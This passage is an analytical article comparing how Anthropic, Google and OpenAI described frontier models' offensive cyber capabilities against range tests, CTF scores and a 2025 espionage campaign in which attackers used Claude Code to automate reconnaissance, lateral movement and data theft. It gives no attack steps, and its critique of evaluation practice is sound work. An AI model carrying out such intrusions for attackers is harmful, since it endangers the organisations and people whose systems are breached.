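| Sonnet 4.5 | A "critical gap" in mostly autonomous operations | Some success on 4 of 9 ranges | Level for the model alone, too reassuring about attackers |
| Opus 4.6 | All current cyber tests saturated | No results on those ranges, and no completion of The Last Ones | Ahead of the evidence |
| Mythos Preview | Able to attack small, weakly secured networks on its own | First completion of a private range | Level |

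The phrase "critical gap" in the Sonnet 4.5 card reasonably described a model that had failed on five ranges and scored near zero on the hardest private CTFs. Anthropic also reported that its red teamers, who test a model by trying to misuse it, thought Sonnet 4.5 was unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". But the company warned that progress could be quick and that specialised toolkits were becoming less necessary, and later results bore out this warning.

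The claim in the Opus 4.6 card is harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", but gave its CyberGym score as 66% in the same sentence. The model also failed to solve two of 18 cryptography challenges and two of seven challenges that involved attacking insecure programs. It saturated only some of the tests, including Cybench and the network challenges.

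Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. The five ranges on which Sonnet 4.5 had failed might still have tracked it, but the Opus 4.6 card contains no results for them. Just over four months earlier, Anthropic had called the gap those ranges exposed critical, yet it did not report whether Opus 4.6 had closed it. AISI's results suggest that Opus 4.6 had not fully closed the gap, since it never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts.

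Anthropic was more careful elsewhere in the card. It acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had failed at many of the hardest tasks, and described the model as useful to both attackers and defenders. It also introduced faster detection of misuse and said it might block malicious traffic in real time, although its policy required neither. The claim of saturation was exaggerated, but it at least led the company to be more cautious.

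### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to *Overview*, another part of the independent summary cited earlier, Anthropic made this decision because of the model's cyber capability, and the company's scaling policy did not require it.

Completing the private range was one of several reasons for concern, and probably not the main one. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox web browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Its CyberGym score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. The browser result is more alarming for most people, because an attack on a widely used browser could affect millions of them, whereas the range's designers had planted its weaknesses.

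The claim about autonomous attacks, reported in *Section 3*, covered only small networks with weak security, which is about the broadest claim that one completed range can support.

Anthropic later made the restriction a regular arrangement by releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks risky cyber tasks, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards. In practice this resembles OpenAI's tiered access, though only OpenAI derived its tiers from a formal cyber threshold.

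In September 2026, Anthropic said that their successors, the 5.1 versions, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The four benchmarks it cited appear to test finding or exploiting software flaws, so the statement is not evidence of progress on completing whole intrusions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, six weeks after the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against real organisations. It attributed the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, to a state-sponsored group and said that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, including reconnaissance, lateral movement and data theft.

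Commentators saw a contradiction. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers must have used an earlier Claude model. Yet Anthropic reported in its card that even Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, seemed unable to run mostly autonomous operations.

The two accounts describe different conditions. In Anthropic's range tests, Sonnet 4.5 had only a command line and standard tools. The attackers had built their own software to coordinate many copies of Claude and connect them to ordinary security tools, and human operators directed the work. Some people defended the card by pointing to this difference, or argued that the campaign was not advanced enough to contradict it.

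A model can also do most of the work in an attack that it could never finish alone. For example, a model that always succeeds at 28 steps of a 32-step attack and always fails at the other four would never complete the attack in an unassisted test. If a person completed those four steps, every attack would succeed, and the model would have performed 87.5% of the steps, which is within the range Anthropic reported. Success rates on unassisted ranges and the share of work done by AI can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

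The 80–90% figure also warrants caution because it is Anthropic's own estimate and measures the share of operations rather than their difficulty. An agent that sends thousands of simple requests can account for most of the activity while people make the few important decisions.

These points justify the card's narrow claim but not the impression it gave. Anthropic treated the failures without a toolkit as "significantly reducing the risk of catastrophic harm". But a capable attacker would have no reason to work without one, and Anthropic knew how much a toolkit could help, because three months earlier it had published results in which older models using Incalmo fully compromised half of the networks. The tests measured the model well, but Anthropic took too much reassurance from them about what people could do with the model and better tools.

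Anthropic may not yet have known how much of the campaign Claude had automated when it finished the card, but that would not excuse its later description. In February 2026, it called the campaign "in part automated by AI", which is true of 80–90% but would lead most readers to imagine a much smaller share.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google uses two thresholds, an alert threshold and a critical capability level, while OpenAI has one set of canary tests and a definition. Reaching the alert threshold is an early warning that a model may be approaching a critical capability level. Google's experts then judge whether the model has reached that level.

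Google reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the cyber alert threshold in August 2026, but its experts judged that the model remained below the critical level. OpenAI had faced a similar situation with GPT-5.3-Codex, which triggered every early warning without proof that it had the underlying ability. Unlike Google, OpenAI treated its model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Either approach can be reasonable, but Google's requires more trust from readers because it replaces a simple rule with a judgement. The model card for 3.7 Flash gives no count of complete attacks, so readers can't tell whether the judgement was easy or close. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had published a preliminary score of zero on 13 complete attacks, and its conclusion that the model was below the critical level was well supported. The wording for 3.7 Flash may be just as accurate, but the published results are too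 limited to show whether it overstates, understates or matches the evidence.

### Do announcements of "firsts" exaggerate the danger?

The opposite criticism is that developers and evaluators exaggerate how dangerous models are when they announce that one has taken over a network for the first time. The network is small and undefended, and a "first" may be a single success among many failures. Developers also have an incentive to exaggerate, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful.

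The charge fits some headlines better than the original reports. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, includes the important qualifier "weakly defended" but omits that the network was simulated and that the model failed in seven of ten attempts. The article states both facts and says that the network lacked defenders and monitoring, so only people who read just the headline would be misled.

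AISI had drawn a narrower conclusion, limited to small and weakly defended systems. One could still object to generalizing from a simulated company to "enterprise systems", since AISI had seen only one range completed. The break-ins of the following months made that generalization look reasonable for poorly protected systems.

OpenAI's cards also show little sign of hype. When its first models solved the two-machine network in August 2025, OpenAI stressed how little skill the scenario required. In later cards it listed the missing defences and the lack of distracting detail beside the scores. It also rated two successive releases below High, which seems unlikely if it wanted to advertise a dangerous model.

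Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners is more open to suspicion, because restricting a model attracts attention to it. But the company also gave up the revenue from a general release, at least for a time, which makes its warning more credible than a press statement alone. The browser results would have justified caution even if no model had completed a cyber range.
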